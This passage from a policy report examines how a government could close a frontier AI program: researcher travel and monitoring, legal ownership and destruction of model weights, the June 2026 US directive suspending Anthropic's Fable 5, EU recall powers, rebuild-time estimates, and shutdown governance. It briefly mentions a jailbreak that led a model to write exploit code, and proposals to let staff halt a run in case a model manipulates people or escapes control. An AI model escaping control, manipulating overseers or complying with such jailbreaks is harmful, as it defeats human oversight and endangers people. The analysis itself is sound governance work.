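China has reportedly gone further by restricting AI researchers' travel. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, Beijing advised AI executives in March 2025 not to travel to the United States. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Ghosh's *China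 Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

China restricts travel for its top AI talent, reportedly to protect trade secrets while it competes with the United States (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). The same restriction would be an odd way to end a program, because while it would keep skilled people from helping other countries, it would also keep them at home, where a later government could put them back to work. A rival might find that more worrying than seeing them leave.

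Travel controls are also among the harshest of these measures. International human rights law recognises a right to leave one's own country, with narrow exceptions for national security. Controls also affect people who have done nothing wrong, and they may discourage students from entering the field or prompt researchers to emigrate before the rules apply to them. However, scientists may support limits more than one would expect. Most of the Russian scientists Ball and Gerber surveyed approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

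### Interviews and tracking

Regular interviews are less drastic. Interviewing 10,000 people twice a year would take about 45 pairs of inspectors, if each pair did two interviews a day for 220 days a year. That is a small inspectorate by arms control standards. Inspectors could ask people where they worked, what they were working on and whether anyone had tried to recruit them, then check the answers against tax records and colleagues' accounts.

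Interviews work only if people feel safe enough to talk. Before the 2003 invasion, UN inspectors in Iraq had the right to question scientists in private. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council on 7 March that only 10 of the 38 people his team had asked had accepted on its terms. Inspectors could not easily tell whether the scientists who refused were hiding something or were just afraid of Saddam Hussein's government. After the war, it turned out that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons.

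Even rare mistakes could harm many people. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 are secretly working on a banned project, and that each round of interviews correctly identifies eight of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the innocent. The inspectors would have 108 suspects, of whom 100 had done nothing wrong. An interview alone should therefore lead only to further enquiries, not to the loss of a job or passport.

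Tracking people between interviews would catch more, but it would mean watching the movements, employers and perhaps the messages of thousands of scientists. If a hostile intelligence service obtained the list of people being tracked, it would also know exactly whom to recruit. A government could reduce both problems by limiting the list to people who had held the most sensitive posts and removing them after a fixed period unless a court extended it.

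### When models do some of the research

MacKenzie and Spinardi assumed that unwritten skill is held by people, and so is lost if they train no successors. This may not be true of AI models. A model that has learned to do research has abilities that nobody has written down, but anyone with its weights can copy those abilities in minutes.

Dennis describes an earlier case of skill being built into equipment. When PCR, a method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, laboratories could buy a machine and learn to operate it. A PCR machine has to be manufactured, whereas running a model takes only chips that its new owner may already have.

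Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. By its own account, people still led about three-quarters of the work. The company used its own models to make these ratings, and it benefits commercially if they look capable.

There is also little sign so far that this is producing a sustained acceleration in progress. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index of model ability. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, and the models released in 2026 are close to that trend. The gains may take time to appear, or the index may measure the wrong abilities, but a sudden speed-up should eventually show up in it.

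Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they fit what the nuclear designers said about their computers, which took over the calculations long before anyone trusted them to replace judgement.

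Relying on models could weaken human judgement too. When the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958, weapon designers relied more on their computer programs. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people began "to lose touch with reality". A later test showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons. AI researchers who mostly supervised models might similarly stay confident while becoming worse at recognising when a result is wrong.

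Staff who relied on the program's models for their research might be able to do less without them than earlier researchers could. In that case, dispersing the staff would do little to prevent a restart if the models survived, because a new team could use them. A modest coding model that has learned the program's private methods could be more useful for a restart than the large model that causes the most concern. The inventory should therefore include the models that staff used internally for research, even if the program never meant to release them.

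Guarding the program's own weights would not remove similar models from the market. If companies sell access to models that can do AI research, a former employee can pay to use one for work they lack the skills to do themselves. Enforcing a treaty's limits on research might then require companies to check what their customers use the models for, which would extend monitoring from a few thousand specialists to everyone who uses the models.

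## Who owns the assets, and who may order them destroyed?

A government that cancels a program may not have the legal power to dispose of everything the program used. A company may own the weights, and an archive may have to approve the destruction of records. Most of the relevant law concerns weapons contracts, government files, exports and product recalls. No court is known to have applied it to the weights of a cancelled national program, and much of what follows is therefore inferred from related cases.

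### Three ways to own a program

| | State laboratory | Contractor-run program | Company under government direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | The government owns and holds them | The contract decides; the company may own them and license them to the government | The company owns and holds them |
| **Chips** | The government owns or leases them | Often the government's, if it paid for them directly | They belong to the company or its cloud provider |
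| **Methods** | The government's, apart from what staff remember | The company keeps what it brought; the government usually has rights in what it paid for | The company's |
| **When funding stops** | The agency keeps everything until someone orders otherwise | The two sides settle who gets what | The company can carry on with other money |

Ownership by a state laboratory gives the government the most control, but the minister who orders the destruction may also have something to hide.

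Ownership varies widely among contractor-run programs. The US government owns Los Alamos and most of the Department of Energy's other national laboratories, but contractors operate them. Under the department's standard terms for these laboratories, the government generally owns the data and software first produced there, so a model trained at one would legally be much like a model from a state laboratory. If the government instead hired a company to train a model in the company's own data centre, the company might own the model.

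A company under government direction has usually paid for its own model. The government influences the company through licences, purchases, orders or informal pressure, and withdrawing federal money would not remove any files from the company's servers.

### Ending a contract

US agencies can end most of their contracts "for convenience", meaning even when the contractor has done nothing wrong. The responsible official only has to decide that ending the contract is in the government's interest, and courts rarely overturn the decision unless the official acted in bad faith or abused their discretion.

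Suppose a company expects to make a $100 million profit on a $1 billion fixed-price contract, and the government ends the contract after the company has spent $300 million. The company can normally recover the $300 million, a reasonable profit on the work it has done and the cost of winding up the contract, but it cannot recover the profit it would have made on the remaining work.

The contractor must stop work and hand over anything, finished or unfinished, that the contract would have required it to deliver. If the contract was for a finished model, that probably includes a half-trained checkpoint. If the contract was only for answers from a model on the contractor's servers, the government may have no claim to the weights.

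The standard termination terms require the contractor to keep records of the terminated work for three years after the final settlement, and don't require it to erase what it keeps. A manager who wiped the training servers the morning after termination might therefore be breaching the contract.

Government rights in software are also poorly suited to decommissioning. Under the Defense Department's usual terms for software that is not sold commercially, the contractor keeps ownership and the government gets a licence. If the government paid for all the development, it can use, change and disclose the software for any purpose. If both paid, the government normally gets rights for government purposes only, which become unlimited after five years. If the contractor paid for everything, the government can do little more than run the software.

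Even unlimited rights would only let the government use and share the model, including by publishing its weights. The government could not make the company delete the weights unless the contract said so. It is unclear whether weights count as software or as data, because the definitions are older than today's models. If the company had adapted a model it already sold, it could delete the government's version and still have the original.

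### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets, which would probably include a company's unpublished weights. The Court also held that a company has no claim if it handed over its secrets knowing how the government was allowed to use them. A contractor that had agreed in advance to deletion would be in a similar position.

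The government has a better argument for not paying compensation if it destroys a model because the model is dangerous. In December 1941 the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that the government owed the companies nothing for the terminals. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) the Court had let Virginia order cedar trees cut down, without paying for them, because they spread a disease to apple orchards.

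A government afraid of its model would rely on these cases, but they don't settle the question. The enemy was approaching Manila, and nobody disputed that the cedars carried the disease, whereas experts might disagree about whether a model was dangerous. The cases don't help a government that cancelled its program to save money. It is also unclear whether they would cover the chips, which are dangerous only in some uses and which other people would gladly buy.

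A government needs legal authority to take property, even if it pays compensation. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. If a law authorises the seizure, the owner normally sues for compensation afterwards, so a dispute over the amount need not delay the destruction.

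### Are weights federal records?

US agencies may not destroy federal records without permission from the National Archives, and doing so wilfully is a crime. A memo of 21 August explains how the rules apply to AI (Government Executive, 2026). The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* classes AI software as a record if an agency creates it, pays a contractor to create it, or significantly modifies a commercial product. Commercial products such as ChatGPT are not records if the agency uses them unmodified.

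The memo doesn't mention weights, but it lists "algorithms, models, or code" written by or for an agency among the materials that are likely to be records. The safer reading is that weights are records if an agency trained the model or paid for the training, because a model can't work without them. One could argue that the wording excludes weights, since software learns them and nobody writes them. A company's own model would normally fall outside the rules, even if the government was telling the company what to do with it.

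An agency can dispose of a record only under an approved schedule, which says how long to keep each type. General schedules cover software that agencies develop themselves and the records of its design and testing. They also let agencies destroy "intermediary" records, which are used to create a later record, once the later one exists. An ordinary checkpoint fits this category fairly well, but a checkpoint from an abandoned run was never used to create a later record and might need a different justification.

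Records of AI training are harder to dispose of because no general schedule covers them. The National Archives says this includes datasets that an agency keeps only for training AI, and that agencies can propose their own schedules. Such a schedule requires public notice, which would be awkward for a secret program. Logs of staff using an AI system become records when the agency captures them and uses them for official business, such as an investigation. By that test, the log of checkpoints that inspectors used to confirm a deletion would almost certainly be a record, even if nobody had treated it as one before.

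A little-used part of the records law could allow faster action. If the Archivist of the United States and the head of an agency agree that records are a continuing menace to life, health or property, the Archivist must eliminate the menace immediately by any necessary method. Regulations under this provision deal with decaying film that can catch fire. The wording might also fit a model that could help to kill people, although nobody seems to have tried to apply it that way. Requiring two officials to agree is a modest safeguard, since the President appoints and can dismiss both.

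### When a court orders evidence kept

The memo does not cover the separate duty to keep evidence for lawsuits. In American courts, this duty begins when a party should reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if no one has filed one yet. A judge can then order a party to keep particular material. If a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against that party.

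In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and others were suing it over copyright. The order covered conversations that users had asked the company to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended in late September.

The National Security Agency (NSA) had a similar problem as its bulk collection of Americans' phone records was being wound down. The court that supervises its surveillance required it to delete the records after five years, but people suing the agency wanted them as evidence. On 10 March 2014 a judge in California ordered the NSA to stop deleting them. Two days later the surveillance court let it keep the old records for the lawsuits but not for intelligence work. The agency still had to hold the records for the litigation after bulk collection ended in November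 2015.

An author who thought a national AI program had trained its model on stolen books could ask for a similar order, and so could someone who believed officials had used the model to spy on them. In the NSA's case, the agency could no longer use the records, and a judge could likewise have the weights encrypted and locked away. This would preserve the evidence but leave a copy that could be stolen.

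### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit one.

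Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, the letter mainly demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination or any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

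Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

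In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations (quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then the company had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a success rate of over 99% for the filter against the reported technique. In it, the company also promises the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

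The directive covered the weights only in part. Lutnick's letter named the models, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Sending the weights abroad would surely have needed a licence, and letting a foreign employee work on them probably would have too. But the published demands did not require Anthropic to delete, surrender or relocate the weights. The company kept them throughout, which is why it could restore the service so quickly.

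Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to do this. Export law covers the "release" of technology to foreigners, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the weights or the code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. The most likely counterargument is that users can train an imitation from enough answers. But the article points out that giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program doesn't count as a release under export rules, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

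Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis and that weights are the clearest case for export control. If so, the order had its strongest legal support for controlling the weights, but it barely affected their storage. It did end public access, for which its legal support was weakest. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

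The order also received little review. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed it and that none had needed to. A quick decision by one department is easier to defend when it can be reversed in 19 days. If the letter had demanded that Anthropic destroy the model, and the company was right that weaker models could do the same things, the mistake would have been permanent.

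The episode also shows that it is much easier to stop using a model than to dispose of it. One letter was enough to stop use because Anthropic ran both versions on servers it controlled or rented, and it chose to obey. To destroy the model, the company would also have had to find the backups, checkpoints and test copies.

### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

The European Union has a more explicit power over general-purpose models. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the request is backed by fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. He says these enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

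An order to withdraw or recall an AI system does not clearly require its destruction. Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines withdrawal as preventing the system's supply on the market, and recall as getting it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. These definitions cover AI systems rather than the models inside them, but they are the best available guide. A developer could comply with both kinds of order while keeping the weights, and a recall might even return more copies to it.

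The omission looks deliberate, or at least meaningful, because the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance lists destroying a dangerous product separately from withdrawing or recalling it. Destruction orders have some precedent in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission has required some companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data.

Article 93 would also be of little use against a government's own program. It covers providers that put models on the European market, and the Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

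### Who should be able to order a halt?

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides the legal part of the problem. An emergency button on an escalator works because the danger is easy to see, stopping is usually safe and anyone may press it. For an AI system, the law has to settle four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence they need and whose expertise counts. In June 2026 Anthropic could cut off access within hours, but there was no agreed answer to the last three questions.

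Perez surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance documents and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully specified what to preserve or when a system may restart. He also used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of them he found no sign that anyone had stopped the system. That figure probably overstates how often people fail to intervene, because a database of harms will miss many cases in which somebody stopped the system in time.

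He would spread the power to stop a system across several places. Companies would have to keep the ability to halt it at each point where that is possible, and a public authority would have emergency power over the infrastructure the system runs on. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence. This is persuasive for a running system, since a single person who holds the only switch may be absent, mistaken or compromised.

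The same arrangement would work badly for destroying a model. Suppose each of five officials has a 2% chance a year of giving a mistaken order, independently of the others. If any one of them can act alone, the chance of at least one mistaken order is about 9.6% a year. If three must agree, the chance that three make the mistake in the same year is under 0.01%. Many people can reasonably be allowed to order a halt, since a mistaken one might lose a few weeks of use. Destruction can't be undone, so several people should have to approve it, and they should not all answer to the same minister.

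### Quick destruction and later accountability

In November 2005, CIA officers destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations of two detainees. The official who gave the order said he wanted to protect the interrogators, whose faces were on the tapes. That may well have been true, but the tapes were also the best evidence of how the CIA had treated the detainees. A federal prosecutor investigated the destruction for nearly three years and charged nobody with it.

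Officials closing an AI program could also have mixed motives for destroying its assets. They might honestly fear that someone would steal the weights, but also have something to hide, such as having used the model to watch political opponents. South Africa's government burned most of its weapons papers in a week, partly for safety reasons, and historians have had to work without them.

A government can destroy the weights immediately and still keep most of what an inquiry would want, because the most dangerous files are often not the most useful evidence. Access logs, orders, internal messages and test results show who used the model and for what. Most of them would not help anyone rebuild it, and officials can remove the parts that would.

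Investigators would need the weights to answer some questions, such as whether somebody had trained the model to favour the ruling party or whether it could repeat passages from a claimant's book. Independent experts could test an isolated copy for a fixed period before its destruction, while a judge heard any objections in private. If the guarded copy had a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, keeping it for 90 days would add a theft risk of about 0.5%. That risk is reasonable when the allegations are serious, but it is harder to justify if the model could cause a catastrophe.

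If a theft looks imminent, officials may have to destroy the weights before anyone has finished testing them. They should still have to copy the logs to a court or an independent inspector first, which takes minutes. Nobody whose conduct appears in those logs should give the order to destroy the weights.

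## How quickly could the program be rebuilt, and what can be arranged in advance?

A government that has lawfully destroyed its model can usually train another, so what the destruction achieves depends on how long rebuilding would take. The fastest route back to the capability determines that time, and closing a slower route does not lengthen it. If a government shreds a $3 billion cluster but overlooks one copy of the weights, it can have the model running again about as soon as if it had kept the cluster.

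These are rough estimates for a rich state that nobody is trying to stop.

| What remains | What takes the time | Rebuild time |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Copying them to a small rack of chips | Hours, or several days from a vault |
| Chips and staff, but no weights | Training the model again | About five months, plus preparation and testing |
| Staff, but no chips or weights | Buying and installing chips, then training | Nine months to a little over three years |
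| Chips, but no weights and a dispersed staff | Recruiting a team, then training | Perhaps one to two years |

Copying one terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, so setting up the rack would probably take longer than loading the model.

The time needed to replace the chips varies widely. Elon Musk's company xAI said it took 122 days in 2024 to assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips in an existing factory building in Memphis. A public project in Edinburgh, described below, will take more than two and a half years.

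The estimate for rebuilding after the staff have dispersed is the least certain. xAI announced its formation in July 2023 and 19 months later released Grok 3, which was competitive with the leading models. But xAI could hire people from other AI laboratories, which would be much harder after a long worldwide halt, when the field's tacit knowledge had faded.

### Training the model again

Suppose the original training run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the program still has 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but achieves 40% of that in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data. Repeating the run would take

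*5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 per second) = 12.5 million seconds*

or about 145 days. With 10,000 chips it would take nearly four years.

This assumes that the staff still have the training data and the recipe, and that the run works the first time. It also leaves out the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. But if a checkpoint from day 100 survived, only 45 days of the run would remain.

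Nobody would sensibly start a four-year run while methods were improving. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that a very long run will be overtaken by a shorter one that starts later with better hardware or a bigger budget. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, then

*longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ ln g years*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For threefold improvement this is about 11 months. The best plan for a government with 10,000 chips would be to wait 16 months for better methods and then train for 11, finishing in 27 months instead of 48. It could do this only if somebody else was still improving the methods and it could learn them.

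Slower progress makes longer training runs worthwhile. For a world with strict limits on AI research, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes yearly gains of 50% in software, 6% in hardware and 3% in investment. These multiply to about 1.64, which makes the longest worthwhile run 740 days. Inspectors would have to watch for small clusters running for two years as well as large ones running for a few months.

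### How fast do methods improve?

Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year combines studies that measured different things. The low end comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study.

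The high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher's analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score on a set of tests, he found the least computing anyone had used to reach it and measured how fast that amount fell. The weighted average was a 57-fold drop per year, and the median was 16-fold. Scher called this a quick analysis that might have major mistakes. He forecast a drop of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

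One reader objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely determined Scher's result, because their developers were widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computing power. Scher removed both and still got 44 and 16, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader also objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. That objection is harder to answer. If the common view of Grok 3 is right, it suggests that a new team with plenty of chips can make up for some missing skill.

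Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The length of the run depends heavily on which rate is used. The next table shows how long the run would take if it began a year after the cancellation.

| Yearly improvement in methods | With 100,000 chips | With 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 4 years |
| 3 times | 48 days | 16 months |
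| 10 times | 14 days | 145 days |
| 60 times | 2 days | 24 days |

At the higher rates, recruiting staff, preparing data and testing the model would take longer than training it. The highest rate also can't last, because two years of it would implausibly cut the training run on 100,000 chips to about an hour.

Scher measured "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the computing needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. This measure suits estimates of rebuild time because the program would be recovering a capability it already had. Catch-up is fast partly because developers can train new models on an older model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of its training computing. If imitating a frontier model saved as much computing, 145 days would become about four. The real saving would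 probably be smaller, because DistilBERT is an old and simple case. Still, a government that erases its weights but keeps a large archive of the model's answers may have kept a good part of what it needs to rebuild.

Epoch AI suspects that most of the gains credited to better algorithms came from better training data. If so, the cancelled program's cleaned and selected data could be more useful to a restarted program than its secret methods, and officials should take as much care in deciding what to do with that data as with the model weights.

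Algorithmic progress might slow under an international halt even if research continued. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement came from growing computing budgets, because some methods help large training runs far more than small ones. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If so, a cap on the size of training runs would limit the gains from such methods. The evidence is thin, because the experiments used no more than 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusions extend to 10²³.

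### How long rivals have to respond

Rebuild time matters to a rival because it limits how long the rival has to notice a restart and respond. If inspectors visit monthly and governments need three months to agree on a response, noticing and agreeing could take up to 120 days. That leaves 25 days to spare if rebuilding takes 145 days, but if it takes 48, the model could be finished while the governments are still negotiating.

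The margin can shrink even if nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of rivals who pause AI development, points out that the visible gap between their capabilities may stay the same while each installs more chips. The gap is then a poor guide to the time available. Suppose a state has 10,000 chips when it cancels its program, and companies there later install another 90,000 to run existing models. Its rebuild time falls from four years to 145 days without any new methods. Rivals should therefore recalculate the rebuild time regularly instead of relying on the figure from the day of cancellation.

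### The Edinburgh supercomputer

Britain recently cancelled and then revived a large public computer. In October 2023 the government announced that the University of Edinburgh would host the country's first exascale machine, one that can do a billion billion calculations a second. It was due to start work in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*.

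A new government shelved the £800 million project on 2 August 2024. It said its predecessor had promised the money but never put it in the department's budget, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The university had already spent £31 million on housing for the machine. Ten months later the same government revived the project with up to £750 million, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*.

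This computer was not considered dangerous and had not yet been bought, so the case shows only how a site and a team survive a cancellation. Both survived well. EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, had installed a 30-megavolt-ampere power supply in 2020, which can run the new machine. In a newsletter written a month after the cancellation, EPCC (2024) said it was still as keen to prepare. Its staff also had other work, because EPCC had the existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, to run until November 2026. Mark Parsons, who was EPCC's director when the government shelved the project, now chairs the group buying the new machine.

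Even so, the restart has been slow. EPCC (2026) reports that the purchasing process began at the end of July 2026, more than 13 months after the government restored the money. Builders are extending the machine room to increase its power supply from 6 to 30 megawatts. They finished the frame in September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer* reports a target of completing the building by the end of 2027, and EPCC expects the service to start in early 2028.

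An unprepared site would presumably have taken longer, since it would also have needed a large new power connection and operating staff. But xAI took 122 days, which suggests that much of the delay in Edinburgh comes from public purchasing rules and a lack of urgency. A government that badly wanted to rebuild its AI program could bypass those rules, so a rival shouldn't count on them to slow it down.

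### What to settle before training starts

No government is known to have published a plan for closing an AI program. The suggestions below are inferences from how other programs ended, and none has been tested on a frontier model.

A register of copies should come first, because nearly every later step depends on it. Each entry would give a checkpoint's hash, its location, the person responsible for it and the model it came from. The register should also list derivative models, training data and stored answers. A 145-day run that saved a checkpoint every hour would produce 3,480 checkpoints. If the software kept each hourly checkpoint for a week and then only one from each week, fewer than 200 would exist at any time. Auditors could test the register each month by choosing 20 entries at random and asking staff to produce the files.

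The software should encrypt every checkpoint as it saves it. Engineers must be able to reload a recent checkpoint quickly after a crash, so they can't wait for several custodians to assemble a split key. One solution is for the cluster to hold a working key for the past week's checkpoints and for older ones to require the split key. Public-key encryption, which uses different keys to encrypt and decrypt, would let the software encrypt files for the custodians without being able to decrypt them. A thief who broke into the cluster could then decrypt only the past week's checkpoints. If those included the finished model, the theft would still be a disaster, so the custodians should take over that model's key as soon as training ends.

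The program also needs a shutdown fund that a budget cut cannot remove, much as reactor owners set aside money for dismantling. A legislature that ends a program often ends all its funding at once, and American agencies generally cannot spend money that Congress has not approved. The guards could then lose their pay on the same day as the researchers. If 1,000 staff cost an average of $1 million each per year and the cluster's electricity costs $86 million per year, the first 90 days would require about $270 million, excluding payments to contractors. The person who controls the fund should not work for the program's director, who may want to spend it on another training run.

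Contracts and staff terms also have to be in place at the start. A company that wants the work may agree to delete its copies on request, admit inspectors and hand over its drives, but it has much less reason to agree after the government has cancelled the contract. The same is true of engineers, whose terms could promise several months' pay after a cancellation, with part of it due only when auditors have matched the register to the files. The payment shouldn't depend on silence about wrongdoing.

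### Who can stop a run

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals for halting a government AGI project, a worried engineer could stop a run through a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk teams within an hour of the run stopping. If those teams found the threat credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within several more hours.

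Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop a run at once, because a model might escape control with very little warning. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power. Requiring a senior person's approval for pauses of more than an hour should reduce that risk.

The board would also review the project before pre-training, after pre-training, before staff used the model internally, and whenever the model was to get more access to other systems. At each point the technical team would have to show that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree, so a divided board would stop the project. If stopping required a supermajority instead, a few enthusiasts could keep a dangerous run going.

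An indefinite pause would leave the weights in place, so the rules should give the board a deadline, perhaps 30 days, for approving a restart. If the board had not approved one by then, the custodians would take over the keys and the closing plan would begin.

### The first 90 days

The following order suits a government that fears its model. A government that only wants to save money could follow the same steps less strictly.

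| Period | Steps |
|---|---|
| Before the announcement | Stop copying and automatic backups; suspend most people's access to the weights; send a copy of the logs to an independent holder |
| Days 1–7 | Announce the closure; guarantee staff pay; switch off the model; order contractors and test partners to freeze their copies |
| Days 8–30 | Compare the register with the files; interview staff; collect drives and laptops; check for court orders and records that the law protects |
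| Days 31–60 | Agree on the list of copies with inspectors; destroy the keys and drives, or seal one copy; switch off the cluster |
| Days 61–90 | Search again for missing copies; begin disposing of the chips; release staff in stages, starting with those who had the least access |

Dismissing staff before securing the weights would be the worst mistake. People who have just lost their jobs may be angry, short of money or convinced that the government is destroying something valuable, and they can act on those motives if their passwords still work. They also know about copies missing from the register, and have little reason to help find them after leaving.

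Suppose 200 people can access the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of taking a copy. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. If news of the closure raises each person's chance to 0.5%, the overall chance rises to about 63%. If officials first cut access to ten people, the overall chance falls to about 5%, even at the higher individual rate. The individual rates are invented, and real decisions to steal are not independent, but limiting access before the announcement would help under almost any assumptions.

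Destroying the cluster too early is a less obvious mistake. Its drives hold many of the copies that officials need to find, and its logs show where other copies went. Workers should not remove a rack until somebody has accounted for every drive in it.

Ninety days may be too short for a program with many contractors, and is certainly too short to resolve a dispute over who owns the weights. Keeping the staff together also means the program could be rebuilt quickly during that time. A rival may dislike that, but for the first few weeks a stolen copy of the weights is a bigger danger than a restart. Acting before the announcement requires some secrecy, so a judge or legislator outside the program should know what is happening.

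### The case for not training the model

Barnett thinks a government that wants to keep the option of restraining AI must never train a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates the setbacks that could remove this option by how easily governments could reverse them. They could reverse a refusal to allow inspections or the growing influence of AI companies, but would find it difficult to regain control of hidden chips. He puts the creation of a dangerous model and the discovery of better training methods in the worst category, "almost impossible" to reverse.

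The first of Hastings-Woodhouse's reviews, before pre-training, is the most important for decommissioning because it is the only one at which the board can refuse approval before there are new weights to dispose of.

The board knows least at that point. Barnett says that nobody can tell exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, and he advises governments to act early to keep their options open instead of waiting for clearer signals. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues sets a cautious limit on training of 10²⁴ operations, below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that the public can already download. A government that stopped at that limit would give up many useful, harmless models.

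An elaborate closing plan might make matters worse if leaders approved a risky run because they believed the plan would let them undo it. The plan should include a plain statement that nobody can guarantee the recovery of every copy.

The main reply to Barnett is that partial measures still gain time. The run in the earlier example was 500 times larger than the treaty would allow. If methods improved threefold a year, it would take about 5.7 years before a run within the limit could produce an equally capable model. At tenfold it would take 2.7 years, and at sixtyfold only 1.5. This is why the treaty would also restrict research.

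Weaker agreements would gain less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that slowing progress without stopping it would still help, because safety researchers would have more time to work before the most dangerous systems arrived.

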